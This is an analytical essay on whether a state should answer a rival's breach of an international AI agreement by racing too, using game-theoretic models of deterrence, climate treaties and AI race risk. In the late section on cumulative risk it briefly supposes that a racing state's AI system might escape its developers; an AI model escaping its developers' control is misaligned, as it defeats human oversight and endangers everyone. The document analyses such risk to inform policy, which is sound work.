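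The value of speeding up depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone made a serious effort to prevent it. Progress since then has followed his forecast much more closely than hers. If the uncertain period will last only a few years anyway, racing can't shorten it by much, but shortening it by even one year could take away a large part of the time safety researchers have.

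### An agreement that nobody defends

A state that expects no response to cheating has less reason to keep its word. Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that China favors limits on AI because it intends to break them. They expect American law to make US companies comply with a treaty, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They add that arms control treaties have limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, so a cheating rival could gain knowledge as well as weapons.

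Their main precedent is the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German rearmament after the First World War. The other parties knew Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to enforce it, and Germany continued. They consider the Soviet Union's record on arms control not much better. They conclude that the chance of a treaty really limiting advanced AI work in autocratic countries is "essentially zero". That conclusion is far too confident, because they cite only failures and make no attempt to count the agreements that states kept.

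The Versailles example shows the cost of doing nothing about a breach, but not that the response has to be in kind, because Germany's neighbors could have tried sanctions or force. Dodge and Hochberg put most of their effort into a different response, denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled workers. They also want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", but they want both policies now, when there is no agreement to breach. A government that followed their advice would have little left to threaten if it later signed a treaty.

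Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors can't check limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any visible change. If a state can't detect a breach, it can't respond to one, and its rival has no reason to fear that it will. That is a good reason to refuse to sign a treaty, as they recommend, but it can't support a policy of signing one and matching any breach. That policy can work only if Katzke and Futerman are right that a superintelligence project would need data centers too large to hide.

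The two pairs also disagree about why a state would cheat. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state that raced alone would get 2 instead of 10, so it would have no reason to cheat even if it knew nobody would respond. Dodge and Hochberg assume that a state gains by cheating. An actual breach would support their assumption but not prove it, because a state in a trust dilemma may also cheat if it wrongly believes the other side already has. A government that cheated out of fear might stop once inspectors showed it that the responder was complying, whereas matching the breach would confirm its suspicions. If the government had cheated in order to win, holding off on matching would give it more time to get ahead.

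## Whether a threat to race can deter

A government can think racing would be a terrible mistake and still want its rival to believe it would race. A rival that expects a breach to start a race has less reason to cheat, and if it never cheats, the government never has to carry out the threat. But the rival knows that carrying out the threat would hurt the government too.

### A threat the rival can see through

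In a game with two moves, the rival goes first and either keeps the agreement or breaks it. If the rival keeps it, each side gets 10. If the rival breaks it, the responder can hold back, which gives the rival 12 and the responder 3, or match the breach, which gives each side 2.

Before the game starts, the responder would like to promise to match any cheating. A rival that believed the promise would keep the agreement, because its payoff would be 10 if it kept the agreement and 2 if it cheated. But once the rival has cheated, the responder can no longer get 10. It gets 3 if it holds back and 2 if it matches, so it holds back. The rival foresees this and cheats, expecting 12.

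The same problem affects promises to cooperate. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyzes countries that promise to match each other's emissions cuts. If both are free to break their promises, they emit as much as they would have without them.

### Ways to burn a bridge

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that it may not matter how much carrying out a threat would hurt the person making it, as long as the other side believes the threat. For example, a pedestrian can stop a truck by walking in front of it, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver.

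His main remedy was to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy that attacks will have to fight it. A government can also hand the decision to somebody bolder, such as a general at the front, or claim that its response is automatic. Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically".

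A government could prepare in several ways to race if its rival broke an AI agreement. Its legislature could pass a law that lifts the national cap as soon as inspectors certify a breach. The government could keep data centers idle and ready, or let the defense ministry decide when to use them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that could enforce agreed rules. A government could in principle program such chips to drop the rules if its rival broke them.

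None of these is as hard to undo as a burned bridge. A legislature can repeal its law, and a president can pressure the inspectors. Schelling worried that the Soviets would expect Washington to find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". An automatic device might start a race, but a race takes years of spending and hiring, and the government could stop at any point, whereas it can't call back a missile.

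It is also hard to see who would want to install the device. A government that signed a treaty because it feared losing control of AI would have to tell its citizens that it had arranged to run that risk automatically. Pressure is more likely to come from AI companies. If they had idle chips and waiting investors, a government might find it very hard to keep the cap in place after a breach. Aarne and Petrie note that an agreement that relies only on inspection would leave both sides with plenty of unrestricted computing power, which they could turn to forbidden uses immediately. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make the resulting race faster. It could also lead the rival to doubt that the cap would last even if it complied, and a rival that expects a race either way has no reason to comply.

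A chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) describes another solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance." Hardly anyone would believe that a government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. But it could take a step that might lead to war by accident, such as moving troops toward a border, and keep up the danger until the other side gave way. A responder could likewise raise its cap in stages, adding a little to the risk of an accident each time, without threatening certain disaster.

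This pressure would work only on a breacher that feared the accident. A government that has secretly trained a model far above the cap has already accepted some of that risk, or doesn't believe in it. It would probably worry more about losing its lead, so a threat to race would do little to deter it if the responder were too far behind to catch up.

### Intending what one would not want to do

Could a government that cares about the consequences sincerely threaten to race? Kavka (1978) considered this question for nuclear weapons in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagined a nation that can prevent an attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

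Kavka argued that the nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate, since this would very likely prevent the attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. But he also argued that a rational and moral government can't form this intention. It knows it would have decisive reasons not to retaliate when the time came, and people can't rationally intend to do something they know they should then refuse to do. The government could pass the decision to vengeful people or to a machine. Otherwise it would have to change its own values until it was willing to retaliate, which Kavka called corrupting itself.

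A state could do this with AI by promoting officials who think loss of control is a fantasy. Its threat to race would then be sincere. But those officials would also be in charge of the country's own AI safety, even in years when nobody had broken the agreement.

Kavka's defense of the intention to retaliate covers only cases in which the threatened harm is at most roughly as large as the harm it prevents, and the threat will very likely work. The defense fails if matching the breach might lead to human extinction, while the main harm from leaving it unanswered would be the responder's loss of standing in the world. David Lewis, replying to Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, agreed that many cases of deterrence involve no paradox, because forming the intention may be too risky or unlikely to succeed.

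Bluffing avoids the moral puzzle, and Kavka thought it would usually be a promising option. He made exceptions for groups that decide collectively and for defenders whose opponents know them well. A democracy that had debated AI risk in public for years would fall under both exceptions.

### Why repetition helps less than usual

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so it is often worthwhile for one to carry out a threat even at a loss to itself. The best-known strategy for repeated dealings is tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. In the game above, matching leaves the responder worse off by 1, but it might gladly accept that loss if doing so brought back an agreement worth 10 a year.

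Suppose the powers face the same choice every year. A rival that cheats gets 12 instead of 10, then loses 8 for each year that both sides race. One year of racing is more than enough to deter it. Now suppose that cheating could produce a decisive breakthrough worth 50. The gain is 40, so it would take five years of racing to cancel it, and by then the responder might be unable to punish the rival. Repetition therefore works well against breaches that bring small advantages but badly against a breach that could bring a decisive one, which a responder would fear most.

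Tit-for-tat also works best when the parties can undo what they did, as when a country lowers a tariff it had raised. Returning to an AI agreement doesn't put either side back where it was. A government can delete a forbidden model it trained, but the engineers still know how they built it, and nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

A rival might also keep each breach too small to be worth a race. *Credible Commitments* describes how such "salami tactics" wear down a threat. A government could exceed the cap by 5%, then relabel a training run as testing, then delay an inspection. Few people would believe that the other side would start a race to superintelligence over any one of these.

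False alarms may be the worst problem. Suppose the United States and China review each other's compliance every six months. In the spring, Chinese analysts notice a new data center in Texas using enough electricity to train a model far above the cap. Its owner is actually running existing models for customers, which the agreement allows, but Beijing concludes that Washington has cheated and lifts its own cap for six months. Washington knows that it has complied, so it sees an unprovoked breach and lifts its cap for the following six months. At the same time, Beijing decides that the Texas site now looks normal and goes back to complying. When Beijing sees that Washington has lifted its cap, it takes this as proof that it was right about Texas and lifts its own again.

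Within a year of the alarm, both countries have trained models that the agreement was supposed to prevent, though neither meant to cheat. Real governments probably wouldn't take turns so neatly. Each would be more likely to keep training models, so one misread electricity bill would have started both countries racing.

Such mistakes can be dangerous even if they are rare. If each side had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any year, and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be about 64%.

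Tit-for-tat can turn one slip into what Robert Axelrod called an "unending echo of alternating defections" (quoted in Barrett 1998). In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett examines a more forgiving strategy called Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than its partner. After a slip, the injured country defects once, which evens the count, and both go back to cooperating.

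That works if both sides agree on how many breaches each has committed. In the Texas case they don't. After Washington's response, Washington counts one breach on each side, while Beijing counts two by Washington and only one of its own. Beijing therefore defects again, and the echo continues. Evidence about Texas that both governments accept would end it. Washington could invite Chinese inspectors in, much as Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. But inspections take time, and an automatic response makes a threat more believable by leaving no time for second thoughts, which also reduces a government's chance of discovering that it made a mistake.

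### Punishing oneself in climate treaties

The closest thing to a full theory of matching comes from Barrett's work on environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) emphasized that no outside authority can enforce these treaties, so the members have to do it themselves. If they respond to a cheater by making smaller emissions cuts, they damage the climate they share with it. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that when a country leaves such a coalition, the coalition punishes it "(and itself)" by cutting less. A state that matched an AI breach would harm itself along with the violator in much the same way.

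In Barrett's 1998 model, each country either cuts its emissions or doesn't. In a small example, cutting costs a country 4 and gives every country, including the one that cuts, a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone loses 1, so no country will cut alone. If two countries cut, each receives a benefit of 6 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 2.

Suppose there are only two countries, and one cheats for a round. Under Getting-Even, the cheater must then go back to cutting while the other country skips a round of cutting. That country gets 3 from the cheater's cut and gives up nothing. If it had forgiven the cheater immediately, it would have received only 2. It therefore prefers to punish, so the threat is believable.

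With three countries, mutual cuts are worth 5 to each (9 minus 4). After one cheats and then returns to cutting, the other two are meant to take a round off from cutting, which gives each of them 3. Each would get 5 by forgiving the cheater at once, so they forgive it. The cheater can predict this, so the threat no longer deters it.

In general, let *c* be the cost of cutting. Let each country's cut be worth *b* to a country that isn't cutting and *d* to one that is. Barrett showed that all *N* countries can keep cutting only if

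*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

In the example, (3 + 4)/3 is about 2.3, so two countries can cooperate fully but three can't. If the cost were 149 and each benefit 1, as many as 150 countries could cooperate fully, but each would gain only 1, because it would receive 150 at a cost of 149. Cooperation can include almost every country when it achieves very little, and tends to break down when countries have most to gain from it.

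Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that a bigger breach offers a bigger reward, so deterring it takes a harsher punishment. But a harsher punishment usually hurts the punishers more too, which makes them less likely to carry it out. He adds that countries can generally leave a treaty by giving notice, so the members have to deter departures as well as cheating. An AI power that wanted to race could likewise withdraw openly without breaking any rule.

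Two AI powers may still be able to cooperate. Barrett found that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in his model, and he saw a "huge qualitative difference" between two players and three. His pessimism would apply more directly if a third power became able to build frontier AI.

But Barrett's explanation of why two countries succeed doesn't transfer easily to AI, because it requires the cheater to go back to complying while its partner takes a turn at breaking the rules. A state caught with a forbidden model would have to comply while the responder trained one too. It might agree to that to save the treaty, but the world would then have two dangerous models. Barrett also assumes that the game never ends and that governments are extremely patient, and neither seems likely in a race to superintelligence.

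The prospect of a shared catastrophe can make cooperation easier, but only under certain conditions. If countries know that warming past a certain point will bring disaster, and that staying below it requires every big emitter's help, each has good reason to cut emissions as long as the others do. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that cooperation breaks down when countries are unsure where the threshold lies. AI seems closer to this second case, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it.

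### Punishing through trade instead

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a way for countries to punish each other without making the original problem worse. He compared tit-for-tat and similar punishments among many countries to a "doomsday device", because they hurt the punishers along with everyone else. His alternative was a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He estimated that with a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it stayed out while everyone else joined. The members would benefit from charging the tariff, so outsiders would have reason to expect them to do it.

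Later work supports the idea for climate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modeled a club with the best possible trade penalties and found that every country would join. A club started by the European Union alone would achieve 33% of the emissions cut from an ideal worldwide carbon price, or 68% if the United States and China were also founding members. Carbon taxes at the border, without a threat of exclusion, would achieve only 3.4%.

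The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a real example. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricts trade in them with countries outside the treaty. India at first refused to join and planned to make more of the chemicals. It signed in 1992, as its potential market shrank and members promised it money to help with the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett writes that when Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties implicitly threatened its trade, and that their threat worked.

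A trade penalty for breaking an AI agreement would let the responder punish its rival without running the risks of a race. But a loss of $10 billion a year, which might persuade a government to cut carbon emissions, would mean little to one that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power on Earth. Nordhaus also wanted new trade law to forbid retaliation against his climate club's tariffs, and both Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept such a ban.

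### When a state would rather race than lose

Supporters of the threat have a good reply to most of these doubts. In the two-move game, the threat fails because the responder gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by matching. If holding back meant being left behind, and that were worth 0, the responder would match and the rival would know it. The government wouldn't need an automatic law or a change of values to make the threat credible. Schelling made the same point about defending one's homeland. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had needed to calculate whether that was the right policy. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who says this is easy to believe when he threatens to race, whether or not he is right about AI.

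In Aarne and Petrie's model, a threat to race can deter cheating if the breach is detected quickly. They value continued cooperation at 1 and winning a race at 1.5, put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 10%, and assume that each side will race once it detects a breach by the other. If inspectors catch the breach early enough that the cheater has only an even chance of winning, cheating is worth about 0.68 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), much less than cooperation. If a hidden head start raised that chance to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the threat would fail. Cheating is worth more than cooperation only when the cheater's chance of winning is above about 74%. If the cheater expected no race in return and was sure to win, cheating would be worth 1.35, even with the same risk of catastrophe.

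The model leaves out the credibility problem, however. Aarne and Petrie give losing a race a value of 0, the same as catastrophe, so a state whose rival is racing has nothing to lose by joining in. They acknowledge this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing is better than catastrophe, the responder has a reason not to race, and a clever rival will take that into account.

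States are most likely to sign an agreement when they think a race could be catastrophic, but the more firmly they believe this, the less credible their threat to race becomes. A government that dismisses the danger can threaten to race convincingly, but it has little reason to sign.

A threat to race is most useful in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the responder would rather race than be left behind and the rival is tempted to race alone but unwilling to risk racing an equal. The threat could easily backfire against a rival that would cheat only out of fear, as in a trust dilemma.

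## How much danger a second racer adds

The breaching state's race is dangerous whatever the responding state does, so the case against racing in response depends on how much danger the responder's own project would add. Two people who agree that superintelligence might kill everyone can therefore still disagree about how to answer a breach.

### Which game the two powers are playing

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that nobody raced, so a state should answer a breach by racing too. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, a state should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. If catastrophe would be bad enough, though, a state does better by holding back even while its rival races, so a breach gives it no reason to start racing.

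Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which a state's best reply to a breach is to race too, but their payoff table is confusing on this point. The first number in each cell usually belongs to the player choosing the row. Read that way, the table gives a state whose rival races 2 for holding back and 1 for racing, so the state should never answer a breach by racing. The table agrees with their description only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.

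According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, since it could defeat any later one or prevent its construction. Under that assumption, a second project does not change the chance of doom, and racing remains the best reply to a rival that races unless doom is certain.

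### Whether the risks add up

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. In its model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. A player that starts gains 1, and each start does expected damage *r* to both players.

Suppose first that the damage adds up, so two starts do 2*r* of damage. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both benefit, since each ends up with 1/2 instead of 0. If *r* is 3/4, each player still does better by starting, whatever its rival does, but both end up at −1/2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 3/2, a player loses more than it gains by starting, so it should hold back even if its rival has started.

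Now suppose a second racer adds no danger, because such a process either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A player whose rival has started gets 1 − *r* by joining and −*r* by staying out, so joining is better by 1 however large *r* is. With *r* at 3/2, a player that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and share a duplex that might be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. But once one neighbor has candles burning, the house will burn down if it is flammable, so the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this situation and suspects that people would do so only by habit, after years of lighting smaller candles safely. A breach can also put two states in this situation.

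Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. Suppose a second start adds a fraction *k* of the damage done by the first, and *r* is the expected damage from the first divided by the benefit of taking part. The responder should then hold back when *kr* is greater than 1. If the second start adds a tenth as much damage as the first, the responder should hold back only when the expected damage from the first is more than ten times the benefit of taking part. A responder could therefore be right to match the breacher's project even if it thought the project was very dangerous.

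*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes the same assumption as the second version of Conitzer's game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which is no larger if both accelerate.

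Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%. A responder that matches raises its chance of coming first from 30% to 50%, which is worth 1.6 (a fifth of the difference between 10 and 2). The cost *c* is the same whether it matches or not, so after a breach the responder should match whatever *c* is. Before a breach, the countries can sustain mutual restraint if *c* is above 1.6, but if it is below 1.6 they are in a prisoner's dilemma and each wants to accelerate regardless of what the other does.

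Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if catastrophe were more likely with two countries accelerating than with one. In the example, the responder should hold back if its own acceleration would add more than 1.6 to the expected cost. The responder should compare the gain from matching with the extra danger it would add, leaving out the danger the breacher has already caused.

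Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this into a general argument about why fear fails to stop a race. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI gets a prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same ruin if it isn't. Because ruin appears in both options, its size cancels out when each state compares leading with following.

Suppose that deployment costs 1 and has an even chance of being safe, and that the winner takes everything. A state will deploy to forestall its rival whenever the prize is worth more than 2. If ruin means a loss of 10, a state without a rival would deploy only for a prize worth more than 12. For any prize between 2 and 12, which the Lowy Institute commentary called the "suicide region", each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If ruin means a loss of 100, the region runs from 2 to 102, so a worse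 catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss but does not deter them from racing.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Refraining from deploying AGI gives no such protection. This is a problem for the argument that matching is self-harm, because a shared danger gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's model, restraint is useless because AI accidents strike everyone, which is the feature that is supposed to make AI special.

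The cancellation also depends on the two states being equally careful. If a state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe becomes a reason to deploy first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". A state with the less safe system has a reason to hold back, which grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and the responder's rushed system has a 40% chance of being safe while the breacher's has 50%. Before ruin is counted, leading is worth 3 more than following, but it raises the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, so the responder should stand aside if the loss from ruin is greater than 30. A state that starts late and has to take more safety shortcuts than the breacher is in this position, even if it believes its intentions are good.

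These models assume, without showing, that a second racer adds no danger. Whether the assumption is right depends on what would go wrong. If nobody's methods can produce a controllable superintelligence, two projects would fail for the same reason, and the second would add little danger. But if disaster comes from someone misreading a test or skipping a safeguard, each project brings its own chance of it. Both kinds of failure seem possible, which is a reason to agree with Conitzer about the middle.

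### A careful state that might still win

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the clearest case for holding back alone. In it, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. The risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

- *s* is the chance that a racing state keeps control of its system if it wins. They set it at 0.85, based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has an *s* of 1, so it never loses control.
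- *W* is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale. Catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race.
- *P* is the responder's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.
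- *B*, which equals (1 − *s*)/σ, is the boost a state gets from racing against one that pauses.

A responder that pauses while the breacher races still has some chance of winning. It equals *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)exp(*B*)), where exp(*B*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *B*. If it wins, nothing goes wrong. Comparing the expected value of pausing with that of matching gives the rule that the responder should hold back when

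*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose the two powers are level (*P* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and σ is 0.2. Then *B* is 0.75. If the responder holds back, it has a 32% chance of finishing first. The breacher finishes first the other 68% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the total risk of catastrophe is 10.2%. If the responder matches, its chance of finishing first rises to 50%, but the total risk rises to 15% because whoever wins has been racing.

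Holding back is therefore worth about 0.32 − 0.102*C*, and matching is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The two are equal when *C* is about 2.2. Losing safely is worth 0 here, so the responder should hold back if the gap between losing safely and catastrophe is more than 2.2 times the gap between winning and losing safely. Someone who regards extinction as far worse than foreign domination will have a *C* well above 2.2. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington thought the two equally bad, so its *C* would be 0 and it should match.

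With the other numbers fixed, *C*, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be, determines which of the three games the two powers are in. If *C* is below about 0.8, each state should race whatever the other does. Between 0.8 and 2.2, each should do what the other does. Above 2.2, each should hold back even if the other races. So people who disagree about which game the powers are in may really disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

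The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. In every row below, *s* is 0.85, *W* is 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the responder matches.

| Responder's position | Chance of winning if it matches | Chance of winning if it holds back | Risk of catastrophe if it holds back | Hold back if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, σ = 0.2 | 50% | 32% | 10.2% | 2.2 |
| Level, σ = 0.1 | 50% | 18% | 12.3% | 8.9 |
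| Ahead, σ = 0.2 | 80% | 65% | 5.2% | 0.3 |
| Behind, σ = 0.2 | 20% | 11% | 13.4% | 4.1 |

When both sides know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1), a little extra speed matters more. Holding back then lowers the responder's chance of winning by more and reduces the risk by less. A smaller winner's advantage has the opposite effect. If *W* were 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold in the first row would fall from 2.2 to about 1.2.

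A leader can hold back because it will probably win anyway, and if it wins while being careful, nobody suffers a catastrophe. A laggard's restraint barely reduces the risk, since the other state will probably win. Roussel and colleagues identify a range of *C* in which these incentives lead to a breach, and they call this world "Subversion". For the leader and laggard in the table, the range is about 0.3 to 1.8. Within it, the laggard should race even if the leader pauses, and the leader should pause even if the laggard races. If China were behind and cheated because of these incentives, the United States would have good reason not to race in response.

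A racer who is behind may also be tempted to take more risk than the odds justify. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition rather than with the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

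Oddly, however, making racing more dangerous in the model can make restraint less attractive. If a racing state had a 50% chance of losing control instead of 15%, the threshold for two level powers would rise from 2.2 to about 4.6. This happens because the model ties risk to speed, so a state that gives up more safety goes faster, and a careful rival has less chance of beating it. That is partly realistic, but a state presumably runs out of precautions that are worth skipping for speed, and after that point more danger would not make it faster.

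A bigger problem is how the model defines a pause. In the first row of the table, the state that "pauses" still has nearly a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence before a rival that is racing, and would build it without any risk. A government that kept its companies under a strict cap on training would have a much smaller chance. As the chance of winning falls, restraint prevents less of the danger, and the threshold rises without limit. If the chance is zero, the risk is 15% whether or not the responder matches, so it should match however bad a catastrophe would be. The model supports competing carefully against a breacher much better than it supports keeping to the broken agreement.

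Roussel and colleagues wanted to show that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, and the model is enough to show that. The essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk.

### When either project can cause the disaster

The case for keeping to the agreement is much stronger if the losing project is dangerous too. A racing state's system might escape its developers months before anyone has a superintelligence, or the race might continue after the first state finishes. Roussel and colleagues list a continued race among the possibilities they left out.

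Let *p* be the chance that the breacher's project causes a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the responder's does, and suppose the two are independent. The responder's project changes the outcome only if the breacher's doesn't cause a catastrophe, so racing in response adds (1 − *p*)*q* to the total risk. If both chances are 15%, the total rises from 15% to 27.75%. That increase is 12.75 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for two evenly matched powers in Roussel and colleagues' model and none in RAND's.

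If the breacher is almost sure to fail, matching adds little danger. With *p* at 95% and *q* at 15%, it adds three quarters of a percentage point. Matching still removes 15% of the remaining chance of survival, though the small increase may make it look harmless.

A responder deciding whether to match should hold back when *C* is at least *w*(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *w* is its chance of winning if it matches and neither project ends in disaster. This assumes that holding back means dropping out of the race completely and that the winner takes everything. With an even chance of winning (*w* = 0.5) and a 15% risk (*q* = 0.15), the threshold for *C* is about 2.8.

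The breacher's own risk, *p*, doesn't appear in that formula. If the breacher's project destroys everything, the responder's choice makes no difference, so the responder should consider only the cases in which the project doesn't. By this reasoning, a government would be wrong to cite the breacher's recklessness as a reason to match, unless it also thought that matching would make the breacher stop or that it could get a safe system working first and use it to prevent the disaster.

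Two of the earlier results also reverse. First, a state that is far behind now has more reason to hold back than one that is ahead, because it would add a whole extra risk for a small chance of success. A state with a 20% chance of winning should hold back when *C* is above 1.1, whereas one with an 80% chance should match until *C* reaches 4.5. Second, a more dangerous project now favors restraint. If hurrying doubled the responder's own risk to 30%, the threshold for an even race would fall from 2.8 to about 1.2.

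In a comment on the forum post, its author accepts that relaxing the assumption about the winner could change the result in this direction. If a loser's misaligned system can also cause doom, and the chance of doom is high enough, the only stable outcome is for both sides to pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise extends a model of the race to include cumulative risks, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

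The figure of 12.75 points assumes that the two 15% risks are independent, which is too strong an assumption, so it is an upper estimate. The United States and China train their systems in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one country's methods is likely to exist in the other's. If the flaws were identical, the second project would add no danger. But a responder can't rely on that, because it would have to be confident that its own engineers, working in a hurry, could make only mistakes that the breacher's engineers would have made anyway.

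### Making the other side hurry

A second racer can also add danger by making the first less careful, even if the second neither causes an accident nor wins. The models above can't show this because they fix the breacher's level of safety as soon as it decides to race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses how careful to be based on what its rivals will do.

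Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team would mind a rival's success. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

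When nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. If enmity (*e*) is at its maximum of 1, and μ is also 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster, three face 67% and five face 80%. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, since it would win anyway, so all of the danger in this example comes from competition. The second racer adds 50 percentage points, more than any later one.

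If that were true of states, holding back after a breach would do far more good than Roussel and colleagues' model suggests, because the breacher would slow down and take care. But the breacher would first have to know that it was unopposed. A government cheating in secret probably expects its rival to find out, or suspects its rival of cheating too, and may keep hurrying for months after the responder has decided to do nothing. It might also hurry for domestic reasons, or be less careful than its rival to begin with. The model doesn't account for any of these possibilities.

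If enmity were lower, so that a rival's success was only half as bad as a disaster, the risk with two teams would fall from 50% to zero. So a responder that could persuade the breacher that losing would be tolerable might reduce the danger more that way than by any decision about its own pace.

Risk can rise as teams learn more about their abilities. If μ is 2, so that ability counts for more than skipping precautions, and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know nothing about either team's ability face no risk. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to skip precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for arms control, since inspections that expose a breach may also show each side how close the other is. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium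 more stable for the same reason.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When μ, the importance of ability relative to precautions, is 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This case seems very different from that of a responder trying to catch up with a breacher that has a head start, because skipping precautions would be one of the responder's few ways to gain ground.

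### What happens after the first move

In most of these models, both sides choose once, at the same time. A real responder chooses after learning what the breacher did, and the breacher can then react. It might stop when confronted, or double its budget when it sees the responder match. The figures above assume that its decision to race is final, which makes matching look better than it is if the breacher could have been persuaded to stop.

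Timing also matters. In another version that Abraham and colleagues describe, countries choose a pace in every round, AGI might arrive in any round, and each country benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the careful pace brings large benefits until it does. A state can therefore be more patient about a breach discovered five years before superintelligence is feasible than about one discovered five weeks before. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to make sense as long as a state gains more from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival.

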